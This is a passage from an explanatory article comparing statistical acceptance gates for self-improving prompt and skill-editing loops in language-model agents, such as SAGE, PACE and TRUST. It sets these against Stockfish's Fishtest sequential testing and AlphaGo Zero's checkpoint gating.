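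Hu and Tang recommend a small audit that plays no part in selection. In their loops with 16 evaluation tasks, they scored the original and latest prompts on 64 other tasks. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had already used to score candidates. The loop's own estimate of its gain was 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed that bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

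But the average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so an audit of 64 tasks often cannot show whether a particular run made progress. Doubling the audit to 128 tasks reduced the typical error to 4.4 points. Detecting gains of a few points requires a few hundred tasks.

### SAGE

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a statistical gate. Its agents improve by editing a skill document, which contains instructions for carrying out tasks and using tools. An existing optimizer, SkillOpt, proposes the edits and normally keeps any edit that raises the average score. SAGE replaces that rule with three conditions.

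Let *w* be the number of tasks the edit newly solves, and *l* the number it breaks. The designer chooses a penalty λ of at least 1 for each broken task. SAGE promotes the edit only if:

1. *w* − λ*l* is above zero.
2. An exact test rejects the hypothesis that the edit wins at most λ/(1 + λ) of discordant tasks.
3. The edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks that the current document solves.

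With λ = 1, the second condition is the ordinary sign test. Ten wins and two losses give a p-value of 0.02. With λ = 2, the condition requires evidence that the edit wins more than two thirds of discordant tasks, and the same result gives a p-value of 0.18.

Wang and colleagues tested SAGE with four language models on five benchmarks, giving both gates the same number of proposals and the same token budget. The table shows the share of already-solved tasks that accepted edits broke and the final score, each averaged over the four models. "Penalty only" compares wins and losses without the statistical test.

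| Benchmark | Solved tasks broken: keep-if-better | SAGE | Final score: keep-if-better | Penalty only | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 35% | 0% | 36.9 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 17% | 0% | 51.7 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| SearchQA | 4% | 3% | 77.2 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| OfficeQA | 42% | 0% | 39.4 | 48.3 | 52.2 |
| ALFWorld | 6% | 3% | 67.7 | 72.1 | 74.5 |

SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, averaging 8.7 points more than keep-if-better. The comparison of wins and losses accounts for 6.2 of those points and the statistical test for 2.5. The gains were largest on LiveMath and OfficeQA, where keep-if-better broke the most tasks.

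The size of this advantage is uncertain. The paper does not report the number of repeated runs, confidence intervals, how many edits each gate accepted, or how many of those were false promotions. Wang and colleagues also tuned SAGE's three settings on held-out data, while keep-if-better has no settings to tune. SAGE directly limits broken tasks, so its lower rate of broken tasks is less surprising than its higher final scores. Its significance level applies to a single comparison, so SAGE does not limit errors over a run that reuses its tasks.

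### How the studies compare

The table lists these results alongside those of the gates described earlier. Gains are in percentage points unless marked otherwise. The looser gate is keep-if-better, except in the simulation by Wu and colleagues, where the looser gate used a 5% level for each test and the stricter gate used a 5% budget for the whole run.

| Study | Stricter gate | Gain, looser gate | Gain, stricter gate | False promotions, looser gate | False promotions, stricter gate |
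|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZayxShawn, planted improvement, 1.5 billion | PACE | 57 | 57 | 42% | 0% |
| ZayxShawn, planted improvement, 3 billion | PACE | 54 | 74 | 30% | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues, large improvements | Statistical Gödel Machine | 1.30 (utility) | 1.25 (utility) | in 4% of runs | in 0.2% of runs |
| Sun and colleagues, 2,000 examples | REUSE | 7.0 | 7.0 | 19% | 0% |
| Gao and colleagues, six settings | TRUST | 23.6 | 24.8 | 46% | 3% |
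| Hamm and Zhang, strong starting prompt | TAME, margin of one standard error | 3.7 | 3.4 | 45% | 23% |
| Hu and Tang, 16 tasks | 5% sign test | 7.2 | 2.0 | 28% harmful | 0 of 3 harmful |
| Hu and Tang, 64 tasks | 5% sign test | 9.3 | 7.7 | 31% harmful | 18% harmful |
| Wang and colleagues, 20 settings | SAGE | 54.6 (final score) | 63.3 (final score) | not reported | not reported |

Every study that counted false promotions found fewer with the stricter gate, but stricter gates did not consistently lead to larger final gains. SAGE is the only gate in the table with a large advantage across many settings. PACE's 20-point lead came from five seeds with highly variable results, and TRUST's average lead over keep-if-better was about one point.

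### Why the results differ

**Size of the evaluation set.** A sign test on 16 tasks can detect only very large gains, so it misses most real improvements. It finished 5.1 points behind keep-if-better with 16 tasks, but only 1.6 points behind with 64. Larger sets also make keep-if-better's mistakes smaller. Hu and Tang found that 19% of its promotions with 16 tasks lowered held-out accuracy by at least 1.8 points, compared with 11% with 256 tasks.

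The results depend on how large the available gains are compared with the noise, so set size alone does not explain them. PACE found its planted improvements with 40 tasks because they were worth more than 50 points.

**How harmful the proposals are.** A strict gate makes more difference when many proposals do slight harm that the noise can hide. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, 61% to 96% of proposals after the first round failed to improve on the incumbent, yet strict gates did not help in the preregistered runs. One reason is that very bad proposals usually score badly, so even keep-if-better rejects them.

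The few good proposals may also come early. When Qwen3.5-4B improved its own one-sentence prompt, the first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain. If a gate rejects such an early rewrite, later rounds may not produce another gain that large.

Lock-in would make a strict gate less necessary when a loop reuses the same tasks and the incumbent's stored score, as Hu and Tang's did. TRUST's evaluation draws a new sample from its pool in each round, so the incumbent's luck on one sample only partly carries over to the next. This could help explain why keep-if-better made so many false promotions in that study, but no experiment has compared the two setups with everything else held constant.

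Reusing evaluation tasks can also do more harm if the proposer sees them. Hamm and Zhang tested this with keep-if-better on six kinds of mathematics problem, using 20 runs for each condition. With 60 evaluation tasks in total, the evaluation score overstated the loop's gain by 6.8 points when the proposer saw failures from those tasks, and by 4.6 points when it saw failures from other tasks. With 240 tasks, the overstatement was about one point in both cases. Loops also gained about four points more on the test set when the proposer could not see the evaluation tasks.

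**Strictness.** A gate can miss some improvements and still finish with a high score, because one large improvement can replace several small ones. TRUST, for example, missed most of the real improvements and still finished slightly ahead of keep-if-better. But a gate can be too strict. When Hamm and Zhang started from a strong prompt, raising the margin from one standard error to two cut the gain from 3.4 points to 1.3. Two of those ten runs promoted nothing.

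**Use of intermediate versions.** Final gains also don't show how well the versions during a run performed. In the same experiment, average performance often fell during runs without a margin. A margin of one standard error prevented these falls, although the final gains were almost the same. TRUST also nearly eliminated such falls.

If every promoted version goes into use, preventing those falls may be worth a smaller final gain. Otherwise, an owner can use keep-if-better to explore and then test the last version on fresh tasks.

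### Stockfish

Game engines have a longer practical record, and testers can always gather new evidence by playing more games. Volunteer developers of the open-source chess engine Stockfish submit changes to Fishtest, a platform that spreads test games over many volunteers' computers. The old and new versions play each other from varied opening positions, swapping colours so that neither gets the easier side.

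Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test. According to its documentation, an ordinary patch first plays fast games, and the test compares the hypothesis that the patch adds nothing with the hypothesis that it adds two points on a version of the Elo rating scale. A two-point gain means scoring roughly 50.3% against the old version. After each batch of games, the test calculates how many times more likely the results are if the patch adds two points than if it adds nothing. The patch passes when this ratio reaches 19 and fails when it falls to 1/19, which gives error rates of about 5% in each direction.

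A patch that passes then plays slower games, with hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5 points. The standard formula for such tests gives the following chances of passing, assuming that the patch is equally good at both speeds:

| True gain in Elo | Fast games | Slow games | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |

The project does not divide an error budget among all its patches, but requiring two independent tests has a similar effect. If 100 of 10,000 patches added two points and the rest did nothing, about 77 real improvements and six useless changes would pass. A test can take more than 100,000 games, which is practical for an engine that plays quickly but not for an agent that may need an hour per task.

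Patches that simplify the code must pass a noninferiority test, with hypotheses of −1.75 and +0.25 points. A simplification with no effect passes both stages about 81% of the time, and one that lowers playing strength by a point passes about 10% of the time, so small losses could accumulate. The developers also play the current version against an earlier release, which would reveal such a decline.

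### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself, used a simpler gate. Each new checkpoint of its neural network played 400 games against the best version so far (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*). If it won more than 55% of them, it became the new best version and produced the next training games. A checkpoint exactly as strong as the best version would pass about 2% of the time, or nearly 3% if exactly 220 wins were enough. A checkpoint with a true winning rate of 55% would pass about half the time.

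The gate decided only which version generated new games, so the network being trained kept learning even when the gate rejected a checkpoint. Small gains could therefore build up until a later checkpoint passed, much as drafts in the Covertype experiment combined several small changes before REUSE tested them. A loop that returns to the incumbent after every rejection loses more when it misses an improvement.

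AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, dropped the gate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that it always generated games with the latest network. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match shows that a system can make great progress without a gate, but not that removing the gate helped, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

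Hu and Tang's formula suggests a possible reason. If training improves the network on average, μ is positive and the best threshold is below zero, so a gate that requires clear evidence of improvement mostly causes delay. With their language models, μ was positive for the first rewrite of a simple TREC prompt, but not for later rewrites, most of which did harm.
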